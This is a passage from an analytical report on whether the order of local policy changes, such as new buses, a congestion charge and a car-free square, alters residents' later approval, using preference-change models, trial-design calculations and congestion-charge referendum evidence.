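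But the two economists treat hunger as part of the outcome, not as a frame, because it affects how someone experiences a meal, whoever chooses the menu. A resident's bus habit looks more like hunger than like a default option. Someone who has grown used to buses may get more out of a town full of them. If so, different orders produce residents who fare differently in the same town, and they can give different answers without disagreeing about the same question. The framework works wherever an analyst draws the line between outcome and frame, and an order audit treats habits as part of the judge. Evaluators should state this choice, because it means that a gap between orders doesn't necessarily show that one group is mistaken.

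The rule also allows evaluators to discard choices that people made under a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, which isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. In the town, evaluators might discard answers from residents who think the new buses are temporary. Discarding answers can make more pairs comparable but never fewer. That is useful, but it also gives a planner a reason to dismiss every angry driver as misinformed. Giving residents the same short factual quiz after every order is safer than judging who seems confused.

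Asking residents which of their own judgements should count doesn't settle the matter. Their answer is another judgement, which they make at a particular time and after going through the changes in a particular order. Evaluators would need a reason to trust it over the others, and asking residents again would raise the same problem.

### "As judged by themselves"

A nudge steers people without removing any of their options, for instance by changing a default. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This phrase leaves open whether people should judge before the nudge or after it. In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, Sugden (2017) defends his earlier claim that Sunstein and Thaler switch between interpretations, and that sticking to either would have made their book *Nudge* less persuasive.

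*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017), the comment that Sugden was answering, describes common cases in which people would make the same judgement before and after the change. A professor who has been meaning to join her pension scheme is glad when the university enrols her automatically, and she would have approved beforehand. A smoker who wants to stop welcomes the graphic warning that finally makes him quit.

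The test is difficult to apply when the nudge creates the approval. Mary would prefer a cheap Bronze health plan if her employer enrolled her in it, and an expensive Gold plan if her employer enrolled her in that instead. She had no earlier preference to consult, and both policies pass if she judges afterwards. Sunstein concedes that the test then gives no unique answer, but he thinks it still rules some policies out, since a plan that Mary came to dislike would fail. To choose between Bronze and Gold, he would look for direct evidence of her welfare or see what informed people select when they have to choose actively. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find the same indeterminacy in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy either way.

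Mary's two worlds end with different plans, while an order audit compares routes to the same plan. If residents come to like whatever town they end up with, they will approve of the finished town after every order, but they would have approved just as warmly of a quite different town. Evaluators can't detect this by reordering the changes, but they may detect some of it by asking residents to compare the finished town with a different one.

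Requiring endorsement both before and after the change handles some cases. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a person who prefers to remain child-free but would be delighted to be a parent after adopting. If a government nudged him into adopting, he would endorse the result afterwards but not beforehand. The nudge would therefore fail the combined test, which matches the usual intuition about the case. But in the town, the test would also block any plan that residents can like only after experiencing it.

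### One set of answers, several verdicts

The choice of rule can change the result of an audit even when nobody disputes the data. Suppose residents rate three versions of the town from 0 to 10. One of these, the rival, has the buses and the car-free square but no charge. Suppose also that all residents agree on the ratings, which avoids the separate problem of combining different opinions.

| When residents answer | Old town | Finished town | Rival without the charge |
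|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first change | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| After buses first | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| After charge first | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The plan passes if the rule is to ask residents afterwards whether they prefer the finished town to the old one. They prefer the finished town by 8 to 4 after one order and by 5 to 3 after the other. If these are the only two orders, the plan is order-invariant under this rule.

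If the rule is to ask afterwards and compare with the rival, the finished town beats it 8 to 7 when the buses come first and loses 5 to 6 when the charge comes first. Under this rule, the same answers make the plan order-dependent.

If the vote is held beforehand, the finished town loses to the old one by 5 to 6. It therefore also fails under unanimous improvement, which gives the original residents a veto. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, with the starting point included as a frame, the two towns are unranked.

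Residents rate the rival above the old town in all three rows, so it is an unambiguous improvement under both of the stricter rules. Those rules can therefore support a change as well as block one, provided that evaluators consider another option. The council still can't conclude that the rival is better than the finished town, because residents who had the buses first disagree.

### Writing the rule

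A yes-or-no verdict is easy to report and makes it clear when two orders disagree, but it hides how highly people rate each option. After the charge-first order, residents would vote for the finished town over the old one, yet they give it 5, less than the 6 they gave the old town at the start. They prefer the finished town only because their rating of the old one has fallen from 6 to 3. Pettigrew gives a similar case with his *Unhappy Parent*. Before adopting, he values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, he values them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both times, so the nudge would pass even a test applied both before and after, but he ends up with a life he barely values.

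Pettigrew's own solution is to take a weighted average of the scores given by a person's different selves. If the earlier self counts for three-quarters, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying child-free, and the nudge fails. But a plan that makes the later self enthusiastic enough can override almost any earlier objection. For the person who would be delighted after adopting, the earlier self rates parenthood at 8 and a child-free life at 12, while the later self rates parenthood at 128. Any weight above one-thirtieth on the later self is then enough to favour adopting. The calculation also assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves, and Carroll and colleagues note that such comparisons are contested.

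It seems best to have residents rate every option, derive a yes-or-no verdict from how each resident ranks them, and publish the ratings as well. The format should stay the same throughout because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

People also give different answers to the same question for no deep reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the comparisons over three to five sessions within two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random.

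Random changes in residents' answers need not favour either side, but they shrink the measured difference between orders. Suppose each resident has a settled view and gives the opposite answer one time in ten. True support of 60% is then measured as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and true support of 40% as 42%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 16. Evaluators can estimate this noise by asking each resident twice, some days apart. They should also set a margin around 50% within which they call the verdict undecided, so that a few wavering residents can't turn agreement into disagreement.

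The right comparison depends on what the council has to decide. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the comparison should be with the old town, but residents may remember it inaccurately after several years, and its traffic would have gone on changing. Evaluators need to say whether they mean the town as it was or as it would have become. A rival endpoint is better for identifying people who merely like whatever they have. However, residents have to imagine it, and a planner could make their own plan look good by choosing a terrible rival. Someone other than the planner should choose the rival, and it should be something the council could build.

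Three moments for asking, three comparisons and two response formats already make 18 possible rules, so evaluators need to choose one before they see any verdicts. They can still report results under other rules if they label those results as secondary.

The town might use the following rule. The judges are all adults who live there the day before the first change, including those who later move away. Six months after the last change, and again two years after that, they rate the old town as they remember it, the finished town, and the town with the buses and the car-free square but no charge. An order passes if at least 53% of them rate the finished town above both alternatives on both occasions, fails if the share is 47% or lower on either occasion, and is otherwise undecided. The plan is order-dependent if one order passes and another fails.

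## Modelling how each order moves people's values

Even with a rule this precise, the town can live through only one order of its changes, so evaluators have to predict the verdicts for the other orders. One way is to model how each change affects residents' values, then run the model with the changes in different orders.

### Changes as functions

In this model, each change is a function that takes residents' value state before the change and returns the state after it. The functions are *f*_A for the buses, *f*_B for the charge and *f*_C for closing the square. Residents who start at *v*₀ end up at *f*_B(*f*_A(*v*₀)) if the buses come before the charge, and at *f*_A(*f*_B(*v*₀)) if the charge comes first. A full order composes all three functions, each acting on the result of the one before. Values are order-invariant if every admissible composition gives the same result from *v*₀.

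Kanwal and Tran use a fuller version of the dynamic reward model's transition rule. Their version tracks people's beliefs separately from their preferences and accounts for how the AI system presents its actions. In practice, a system can't observe preferences or beliefs and has to infer them from what people do and say.

A single number is enough to show how order effects arise. Let *s* be residents' support for the finished town, from 0 (outright rejection) to 1 (full approval). All residents are alike. Their support starts at 0.4, and the town passes if it ends at 0.5 or more.

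Suppose first that each change adds a fixed amount: 0.25 for the buses, −0.1 for the charge and 0.1 for the square. A sum is the same in any order, so these functions commute, and support ends at 0.65 whichever of the six orders is used.

The order of fixed shifts can matter if one of them would take support past the end of the scale. Suppose support starts at 0.4 and has a maximum of 1, and one change adds 0.7 while another subtracts 0.3. Adding first takes support to 1, and then down to 0.7. Subtracting first takes it to 0.1, and then up to 0.8.

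Changes can also commute when the size of each shift depends on the current state. Someone who follows Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by a fixed factor for each piece of evidence. Evidence that doubles the odds raises a belief of 0.5 to 0.67, but a belief of 0.2 only to 0.33. The order of the evidence makes no difference to the final belief, as *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* notes, because multiplying the odds by a factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. Changes commute if each one adds a fixed amount on some shared scale.

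### A worked example

Most shifts that depend on the current state don't have such a scale in common. Suppose each change pulls support part of the way towards a target:

*s* → *s* + *k*(*g* − *s*)

Here *g* is the target and *k* is the strength of the pull. The buses pull support towards 0.9, the charge towards 0.2 and the square towards 0.6. Each has *k* = 0.5, so it moves support halfway to its target.

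The buses take support from 0.4 to 0.65, and the charge then takes it to 0.425. In the opposite order, the charge takes it to 0.3 and the buses then take it to 0.60. To see where the gap of 0.175 comes from, rewrite the pull as (1 − *k*)*s* + *kg* and apply it twice. A then B gives

(1 − *k*_A)(1 − *k*_B)*s* + (1 − *k*_B)*k*_A*g*_A + *k*_B*g*_B

Swapping the letters gives the result for B then A. When we subtract the first from the second, the starting support cancels and the gap is

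*k*_A · *k*_B · (*g*_A − *g*_B) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175

With all three changes, the six orders give six different results:

| Order | After first change | After second | At the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC: buses, charge, square | 0.65 | 0.425 | 0.5125 | Pass |
| ACB: buses, square, charge | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.4125 | Fail |
| BAC: charge, buses, square | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pass |
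| BCA: charge, square, buses | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.675 | Pass |
| CAB: square, buses, charge | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 | Fail |
| CBA: square, charge, buses | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.625 | Pass |

Later changes affect final support more because each pull halves the influence of everything before it. The last target counts for half of the final support, the second for a quarter, and the first target and the starting support for an eighth each. Both failing orders end with the charge, so its target counts for half of their final support.

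The two-change gap is zero if the two targets are the same, and it shrinks quickly as the pulls weaken, because it is proportional to the product of the two strengths. With *k* = 0.1 for every change, all six orders end between 0.438 and 0.452, so the plan fails in any order. With *k* = 1, the final value depends only on the last change.

This model contradicts the story that opened the report, in which residents approved after "buses, square, charge" but not after "charge, square, buses". In the model, the first of these orders is the worst of the six and the second is the best. Neither the story nor the model is right by default, so evaluators need evidence about which kind of order effect to expect.

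### Whether later changes really weigh more

Pulls are a common way to model changing preferences. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022), a pull represents the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they see often. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) uses the same formula to describe a user's new preferences as a weighted mix of old ones and recent data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) combines three pulls: towards the values of a person's neighbours, towards values that suit current conditions, and towards an AI assistant's record of what the person used to value.

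Psychologists have tested a closely related model, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, in which the effect of new evidence depends on the current belief. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) sets out the version for judging a single claim. Negative evidence moves a belief in proportion to how strong it already is, and positive evidence in proportion to how far it is from certainty. Negative evidence therefore acts as a pull towards 0 and positive evidence as a pull towards 1, so the gap formula predicts an order effect when the evidence is mixed and none when it all points the same way.

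*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) and *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) both state that the model predicts no order effect when the evidence is consistent. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports two experimental findings that fit the formula. Later evidence weighed more when the evidence conflicted, and this effect grew as the conflicting items lay farther apart.

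Other research finds that earlier information weighs more. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), an arbitrary number affected people's estimates more when they saw it before the relevant information than after. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes one way this could happen. A person who starts with several possible views of the world may discard some after the first piece of evidence and interpret later evidence using only those that remain. Residents might similarly decide in the first year that the council is hostile to drivers, and interpret later changes in that light.

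The most direct evidence on pulls is mixed. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, showed students one other person's opinion and measured how far the students' own opinions moved. In the first experiment, with 89 students, the shift grew roughly linearly with the distance between the two opinions, by about 0.34 points per point of distance, as a pull with a constant *k* would predict. But when students received a second message from the same person, they moved much less. The researchers concluded that first impressions matter most, and questioned models that keep the strength of influence constant.

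Suppose the town's changes behave similarly, so that *k* is 0.5 for the first change, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third, whichever changes those are. The first target now counts for about 33% of the final support, the second for 22% and the third for 12.5%. The previously worst order, with the buses first and the charge last, becomes the best, with final support of 0.58, while the previously best order, with the charge first and the buses last, becomes the worst, with 0.44.

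Other evidence supports fixed shifts. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction by about the same amount. In an example from the Yale Alumni Magazine, information that free school lunches reduce dropout makes both supporters and opponents more favourable, but they still disagree. A pull would have brought them closer together. With *k* = 0.5, the gap between residents at 0.2 and 0.8 would shrink from 0.6 to 0.3.

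Evaluators can find out which model suits a particular change by checking whether supporters and opponents end up closer together. Asking everyone twice beforehand matters here too, because random variation in answers can look like a pull. Someone who gives an unusually extreme answer once will tend to give a milder one next time, even if nothing has changed.

### Changing the assumptions

**Habit.** In the original story, residents who already use the bus have less reason to resent the charge, but a model that tracks only support leaves this out. We can add a second number to the value state, *h*, which is 0 before the buses arrive and 1 afterwards. The charge then pulls support towards 0.2 + 0.6*h*, which is 0.2 if the charge comes before the buses and 0.8 if it comes after them. All six orders now pass, and the two that failed before rank highest. If the habit takes a year to form, the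 length of the gap between the buses and the charge matters too.

A hidden part of the value state can create an order effect even when support looks the same at the start. *Message Order Selects Opposite Collective Opinions on Laplacian-Cospectral Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models each person with a visible opinion and a hidden "context" number. Two equally strong messages, neither of which favours a side, turn some of the hidden context into opinion, moving the opinion from 0 to +0.01 in one order and to −0.01 in the other. Evaluators who measured only opinions would find two identical people before the messages and could not explain why they differed afterwards.

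People may ignore a change that is too far from their current views. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard model in which two people's opinions pull on each other only if they are close enough. Suppose residents ignore any change whose target is more than 0.4 from their current support. At the start they ignore the buses, whose target is 0.5 away. The only order that passes is the square, then the buses, then the charge. The square raises support to 0.5, which is close enough to the buses' target for the buses to raise it to 0.7. The charge's target is then too far away to lower support. If the limit were 0.39, every order would fail.

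It isn't clear how common such limits are. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* cites experiments in which opinion change grew with distance up to a point and then declined. Takács and colleagues found no sign of a decline in their first experiment, and in their second, people still moved towards distant opinions on average.

Here are the results under five sets of assumptions, rounded to two decimals:

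| Order | Fixed shifts | Constant pulls | Fading pulls | Bus habit | Distant changes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ACB | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| BAC | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| BCA | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| CAB | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| CBA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Orders that pass | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

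**Social influence.** Conversations between residents can make the order matter even when each change shifts support by a fixed amount. Suppose half the residents drive, half ride the bus, and all start with a support level of 0.5. The buses raise everyone's support by 0.2, and the charge lowers only drivers' support, by 0.4. After each change, riders talk to drivers and move halfway to the drivers' level of support, but these conversations don't affect drivers.

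Drivers end at 0.3 in either order. Riders end at 0.5 if the buses come first and at 0.4 if the charge comes first, because they then hear the drivers' anger about the charge for two rounds instead of one. A later survey could show that this difference is temporary, since riders will eventually reach 0.3 in both orders if the conversations continue. If riders and drivers influenced each other equally, average support would be the same after both orders.

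Gradual averaging like this shrinks small differences, but other kinds of influence amplify them. In the second part of their model, Niu and colleagues give the two messages to four members of a 16-person network, with two people receiving them in each order, so that the effects on average opinion cancel out. People then influence each other by a rule that strengthens whatever leaning they already have, and the whole network settles on one side. Reversing the order of the messages for all four people reverses the final consensus. The winning side also depends on who is connected to whom. The model isn't fitted to data, but it shows that a tiny order effect can matter if it arises before people in a town have settled on a view.

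The order in which people speak can also matter. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (2023) gives an example in which two people tell each other only whether their belief is above a certain level. They can settle on very different beliefs depending on who speaks first.

A change can also affect how common different kinds of people are in a population. In the model of *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), AI makes cooperation credible, so people willing to cooperate if others do can cooperate more often. But this puts them at a material disadvantage, and their share of the population falls over time. If a change with such an effect comes early, the population has longer to shift before the last change.

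**Consent at each step.** Suppose the council can make the first change on its own authority but needs support of at least 0.5 before each later one. With constant pulls, the three orders that pass most comfortably all stop after the charge is introduced. Two begin with the charge, which lowers support to 0.3. The third closes the square first, and support is 0.35 after the charge. The fourth passing order starts with the buses but also stops after the charge, with support at 0.425.

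Only two orders reach the finished town, and they are the two that residents reject at the end. Both leave the charge until last, so support stays high enough to pass every vote and falls only after the last one. Requiring consent at each step therefore excludes every order that would have ended in approval.

A consent rule can make the order of changes matter even if their combined effect on support would otherwise be the same in either order. If support starts at 0.5, the buses raise it by 0.3 and the charge lowers it by 0.2, then without the rule support ends at 0.6 in both orders. But if the charge comes first, support drops to 0.3, which is too low for the rule to allow the buses.

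### Where the numbers could come from

Evaluators could get estimates from towns that have made one of the changes, from small trials or from psychology experiments. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each extra viewing of a product's shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. For someone whose rating is 4 and whose target is 7, that is a pull of about 0.07, and ten such viewings would add up to about 0.5. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase per viewing was only 0.03 points. Product shapes are very different from a congestion charge, so numbers like these are at best a starting point.

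Records of behaviour are more plentiful. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses 1,554 sustained patterns in what users engaged with online. In 77% of them, users kept returning to the same category, and in 13% their interest faded. But a record of what people click on doesn't show what they would endorse, and it partly reflects what the platform showed them.

Even perfect data on each change alone can leave the parameters undetermined. Suppose evaluators know that the buses alone raise support from 0.4 to 0.65. This fits either a pull of 0.5 towards 0.9 or a pull of 1 towards 0.65. If the charge alone lowers support from 0.4 to 0.3, that also fits more than one pair of values. Depending on which values are used, the gap in final support between the two orders ranges from 0.10 to 0.35. Data from residents who start at different levels of support would help narrow this range, because their shifts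 show how each effect depends on current support, whereas data from more residents who start at 0.4 would not.

*Diagnosing parameter unidentifiability in stochastic dynamics with an application to flocking models* (2026) suggests a way to find such problems before collecting data. Researchers choose parameter values, generate artificial data from the model, and check whether their method recovers those values. Borile and colleagues tested a pull with a distance limit this way and overestimated its strength by 10–15%, even though they knew everyone's starting opinion and which interactions had succeeded. If evaluators overestimated both pulls in the town by that much, they would exaggerate the two-change gap by 21–32%.

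Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured people's beliefs after each message in a conversation with a persuasive language model. About half the people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. If half the town has *k* = 0.5 and the other half has *k* = 0, the average gap between the buses-first and charge-first orders is 0.0875, but a model that gives everyone the average *k* of 0.25 predicts half that. If support also drifts back towards its old level between changes, early changes lose even more of their influence.

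Parameters may also go out of date. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models trained on participants' choices became less accurate within two weeks. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that keeps correcting its estimates of people's susceptibility while a controller steers their opinions. In the town, however, this method would have data only from the order already under way, when it would be too late to choose a different first change.

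### How errors spread

Errors in a long plan can shrink or grow, depending on the model. With fixed shifts, an error of 0.02 per step, always in the same direction, adds up to 0.2 after ten steps. Each pull shrinks the effect of everything before it, including errors. With *k* = 0.5, the same error never adds up to more than 0.04, and with *k* = 0.1 it stays below 0.2 however long the plan is. With thresholds, a small error can have a large effect. In the town, lowering the distance limit from 0.4 to 0.39 cuts final support in one order from 0.70 to 0.35.

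Some errors affect one order more than another. With constant pulls, the order "buses, charge, square" passes by only 0.0125. The last target counts for half, so an error of 0.025 in the target for the square would be enough to make this order fail. The starting support would have to be wrong by 0.1 to have the same effect. An error in starting support shifts all six results equally, so it can change which orders pass but not their ranking.

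### Why good forecasts of single steps can rank orders wrongly

The most serious errors come from choosing the wrong kind of model. If evaluators test each change alone on residents who start at 0.4, the fixed-shift, constant-pull, fading-pull and bus-habit models all predict 0.65 after the buses, 0.3 after the charge and 0.5 after the square. All four could therefore predict single changes perfectly. But every order passes under two of them, and the other two give different best and worst orders.

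Moore and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated people. They compared three simulators by how closely each reproduced real participants' beliefs after a conversation, and the average errors were almost identical, at 0.143, 0.145 and 0.145. They then used the simulators to rank six persuaders. One persuader, which only repeated that the claim was true or false, came last with one simulator, second with another and first with the third. A small forecasting error therefore didn't guarantee a reliable ranking, although the two tests aren't perfectly matched, because the error scores came from a single topic and the rankings from 27.

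Testing just two changes in both orders can separate the four models that agree about single changes. The models predict the following support after the buses and the charge:

| Model | Buses, then charge | Charge, then buses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shifts | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Constant pulls | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Fading pulls | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Bus habit | 0.73 | 0.60 |

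## Testing different orders on real people

A population can go through the changes in only one order, so testing several orders on real people means comparing different groups that were alike at the start.

### Giving different groups different orders

The most direct way to get such groups is for evaluators to recruit volunteers and randomly assign half of them to each order. The groups will then be alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If their verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, something that happened after the assignment must have caused the difference.

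Assigning individuals to different orders works for changes that can affect one person without affecting their neighbour. For example, volunteers could get a free bus pass and pay a driving charge through a phone app, with half starting with the pass and half with the charge. But a town can't close its market square to only half the people who cross it. For shared changes like this, evaluators have to assign whole districts or towns to each order.

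Evaluators can also use a third group, which goes through none of the changes, to see how far opinions would have moved anyway. They don't need this group to compare the two orders, since the first two groups live through the same elections and fuel prices.

Three changes can be made in six orders, and a council may not be able to afford six groups. A *Latin square* needs only three. With A for the buses, B for the charge and C for the square, the groups could follow ABC, BCA and CAB, so that every change comes first once, second once and third once. But whenever the charge isn't first in these orders, it comes straight after the buses. If people mind it less when it comes later, evaluators can't tell whether the position or the buses made the difference. Avoiding this problem with three changes takes all six orders. With four changes, it takes only four orders, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and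 DACB, in which each change comes straight after every other change exactly once.

A Latin square can also leave out the only order that leads to a different result. In the earlier model where residents ignore distant changes, only CAB ends in approval. The square without CAB consists of ACB, CBA and BAC, so evaluators who used it would see three rejections and report that the order made no difference.

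In a staggered rollout, every district gets the changes eventually, but on different dates that evaluators draw at random. Councils may find this easier to accept, since no district misses out. Because the dates differ, a jump in fuel prices hits different districts at different stages of the plan. For an audit, evaluators have to draw the dates for the buses and the charge separately, so that some districts get the charge first. If every district gets the buses first and only the starting date varies, evaluators can't compare the two orders.

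Neighbouring districts can affect each other's results. Residents who are already paying the charge may notice that the next district has new buses instead, and resent it. That resentment wouldn't exist if the whole town followed one order. Using separate towns reduces the problem but costs more.

When nobody can randomise the order, evaluators can look for towns that happened to make the same changes in different orders. They should compare how much support changed in each town, since the towns probably started from different levels. The comparison can still be biased, because councils choose their orders for reasons. If councils put the buses first when they expect trouble from drivers, the buses-first towns will be the ones where drivers were angriest to begin with.

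### Why people can't try both orders in turn

Medical researchers often give each patient two treatments, with a break in between so that the first can wear off. Half the patients start with one treatment and half with the other. This *crossover design* compares each patient with themselves, so it usually needs far fewer patients than a trial that gives each patient only one treatment.

For an order audit, a group would get the buses and then the charge, the council would undo both, and the same group would get the charge first and then the buses. The design fails if the first round has lasting effects, which are what the audit is meant to detect.

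The bus-habit model from the previous section gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that undoing the changes leaves people's support and habits as they were. The groups then end each round as follows:

| Group | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
| Buses first, then charge first | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Charge first, then buses first | 0.60 | 0.78 |

In round one, when both changes are new to everyone, buses first scores 0.125 higher than charge first. Averaging the two rounds removes most of that gap, with buses first at 0.75 and charge first at 0.72. Evaluators who run only the first group get the ranking backwards, because that group's charge-first round ends higher than its buses-first round. People in the charge-first round already ride the bus, so they accept the charge easily.

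A longer break between rounds would help if annoyance were the only effect left over from the first round, but it won't make people forget how to use the bus. Evaluators can always discard the second round, but that leaves them with two groups that each went through one order, a design they could have used from the start.

### How many people it takes

Under the constant-pull model, support ended at 0.425 after "buses, then charge" and at 0.60 after "charge, then buses". Suppose these are the shares of residents who approve. Evaluators might want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people they need for each order is

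*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.60 and 0.425, this gives 7.84 × 0.484 / 0.0306, or about 125 people per order.

That figure assumes that evaluators assign people one by one. If they assign whole communities, neighbours use the same bus service, read the same local paper and hear each other's opinions, so the hundredth resident surveyed adds much less information than the first. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each community and *ρ* is the correlation between their opinions. With 100 people per community and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95. The evaluators then need about 745 people per order, which means eight communities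 per order and sixteen in all.

Surveying more people in each community barely reduces the number of communities needed. With 1,000 people per community, evaluators would still need seven communities per order, rather than eight. The estimate of eight is also slightly too low, because evaluators have to use a small number of communities to estimate how much communities differ. Allowing for that raises it to nine.

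Detecting a gap between groups also takes fewer people than establishing whether a majority in each group approves. With 125 people in a group, an approval rate of 42.5% has a margin of error of nearly nine points, so the true rate could be above half. To show with the same power that the true rate is below half, evaluators need about 350 people in the group.

Smaller gaps take many more people to detect. If one order ends at 52.5% and the other at 47.5%, the verdicts still differ, but detecting the gap takes about 1,570 people per order, or 94 communities of 100. Comparing all six orders of three changes also takes more people, because there are fifteen pairs and each needs a stricter test to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Detecting the original gap in any given pair then takes about 226 people per order, or 14 communities, for a total of 84 communities.

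### Cities that voted before or after a congestion charge

Nobody has randomised 84 towns. The best real comparison comes from cities that introduced, or tried to introduce, a congestion charge.

Stockholm voted on its congestion charges after a trial, and support rose from 34% just before the trial to 53% at the referendum. Eliasson's surveys also show support at 43% of those with an opinion in 2004 and at 65% by December 2007. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that opponents had called for the referendum because they were confident of winning. They probably would have won if it had been held a year earlier.

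Edinburgh in 2005 and Manchester in 2008 voted without a trial, and the University of Aberdeen puts the vote against at over 70% in both. Manchester's result is particularly relevant to an order audit because the region's plan, worth about £3 billion, would have improved buses, trams and trains before any driver paid a charge. Voters rejected it by 78.8% to 21.2%. *Voting on Sustainable Transport* (Sherriff, 2014) quotes a member of the planning team who recalled that very few people understood that public transport was the major component, and that even fewer knew it had to come first. Residents who haven't heard of a promised order can't take it into account when they vote. Sherriff belonged to a group that campaigned for the plan, so he may be inclined to blame poor communication.

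Living with a congestion charge before voting on it doesn't guarantee approval, as Gothenburg's experience shows. Opposition there was stronger than in Stockholm and congestion was lighter, but politicians wanted a deal like Stockholm's with the national government for infrastructure money. The charge began in January 2013. In an advisory referendum in September 2014, about 57% voted against it, but the city kept it.

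New York started charging most drivers $9 to enter lower Manhattan in January 2025. The month before, 29% of voters statewide supported the plan and 51% opposed it, according to Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026). By March, 33% wanted to keep the toll and 40% wanted to end it. Among city voters, support rose from 32% in December to 42% in March, when 35% were opposed.

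The pollsters had changed their question by March, so these polls may not repeat Stockholm as closely as they appear to. NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls, city voters approve* (2025) reports that they told people Governor Hochul said the toll was working and President Trump called it an unfair tax on commuters, then asked whether it should remain. Some of the rise may therefore reflect what people thought of Hochul and Trump. With that wording, statewide support for keeping the toll went to 39% in May and 37% in June, according to Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025). The June poll had a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the last drop may be sampling error. In the same poll, suburban voters near the city wanted to end the toll by two to one.

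Another survey, from early February 2025, shows how much the wording of a question can matter. Only 37% of city voters supported the toll, according to a press release from the Partnership for New York City, a business group that favours it. Audacy's *6 in 10 NYC voters want congestion pricing to continue* reports that about 60% in the same survey wanted to keep the toll. People can dislike a policy without wanting it cancelled. If evaluators asked one question after the buses-first order and the other after the charge-first order, they could find a gap of more than 20 points even if the order had no effect on opinion.

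The toll had reduced traffic by about 11% after a year, according to official figures in Bloomberg's *NYC Taxis and Buses Pick Up Speed With Congestion Toll* (2026). Acadia Center's *Congestion Pricing* cites a poll in which 57% of city residents wanted the toll to continue. Acadia Center campaigns for clean energy and doesn't name the poll, so its figure is weaker evidence than the Siena series.

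These cities differ in when people gave or refused their consent. None of the comparisons involves the same changes in two different orders, so they are relevant to the timing in the endorsement rule instead. The date may matter even among votes held before a change. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2025) describes a "valley of political death", in which support for charging plans around the world has fallen in the weeks before they start and recovered in the weeks after.

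The cities also differ in other ways, any of which could have moved opinion. In Stockholm, the mayor had promised no charge, which made people angrier before the trial. Press coverage turned from mostly negative to mostly positive once the trial began, and after the vote politicians agreed to spend the revenue on a new bypass. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) describes how Hochul paused New York's toll, brought it back at a lower price and later became its most visible champion.

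In one comparison, Eliasson and a colleague tried to account for such differences by surveying Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon. They found that the same factors, such as concern for the environment and views on taxation, shaped attitudes to charging in similar ways in all three cities. Yet Stockholm was much more favourable, and the only factor they found that could explain this was that it already had a charge. Before its trial, opinion there had been much like opinion in the other two. This is good evidence that experience of a charge affects attitudes, but since only Stockholm had one, something else about the city could still be responsible.

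### Changes that people don't notice

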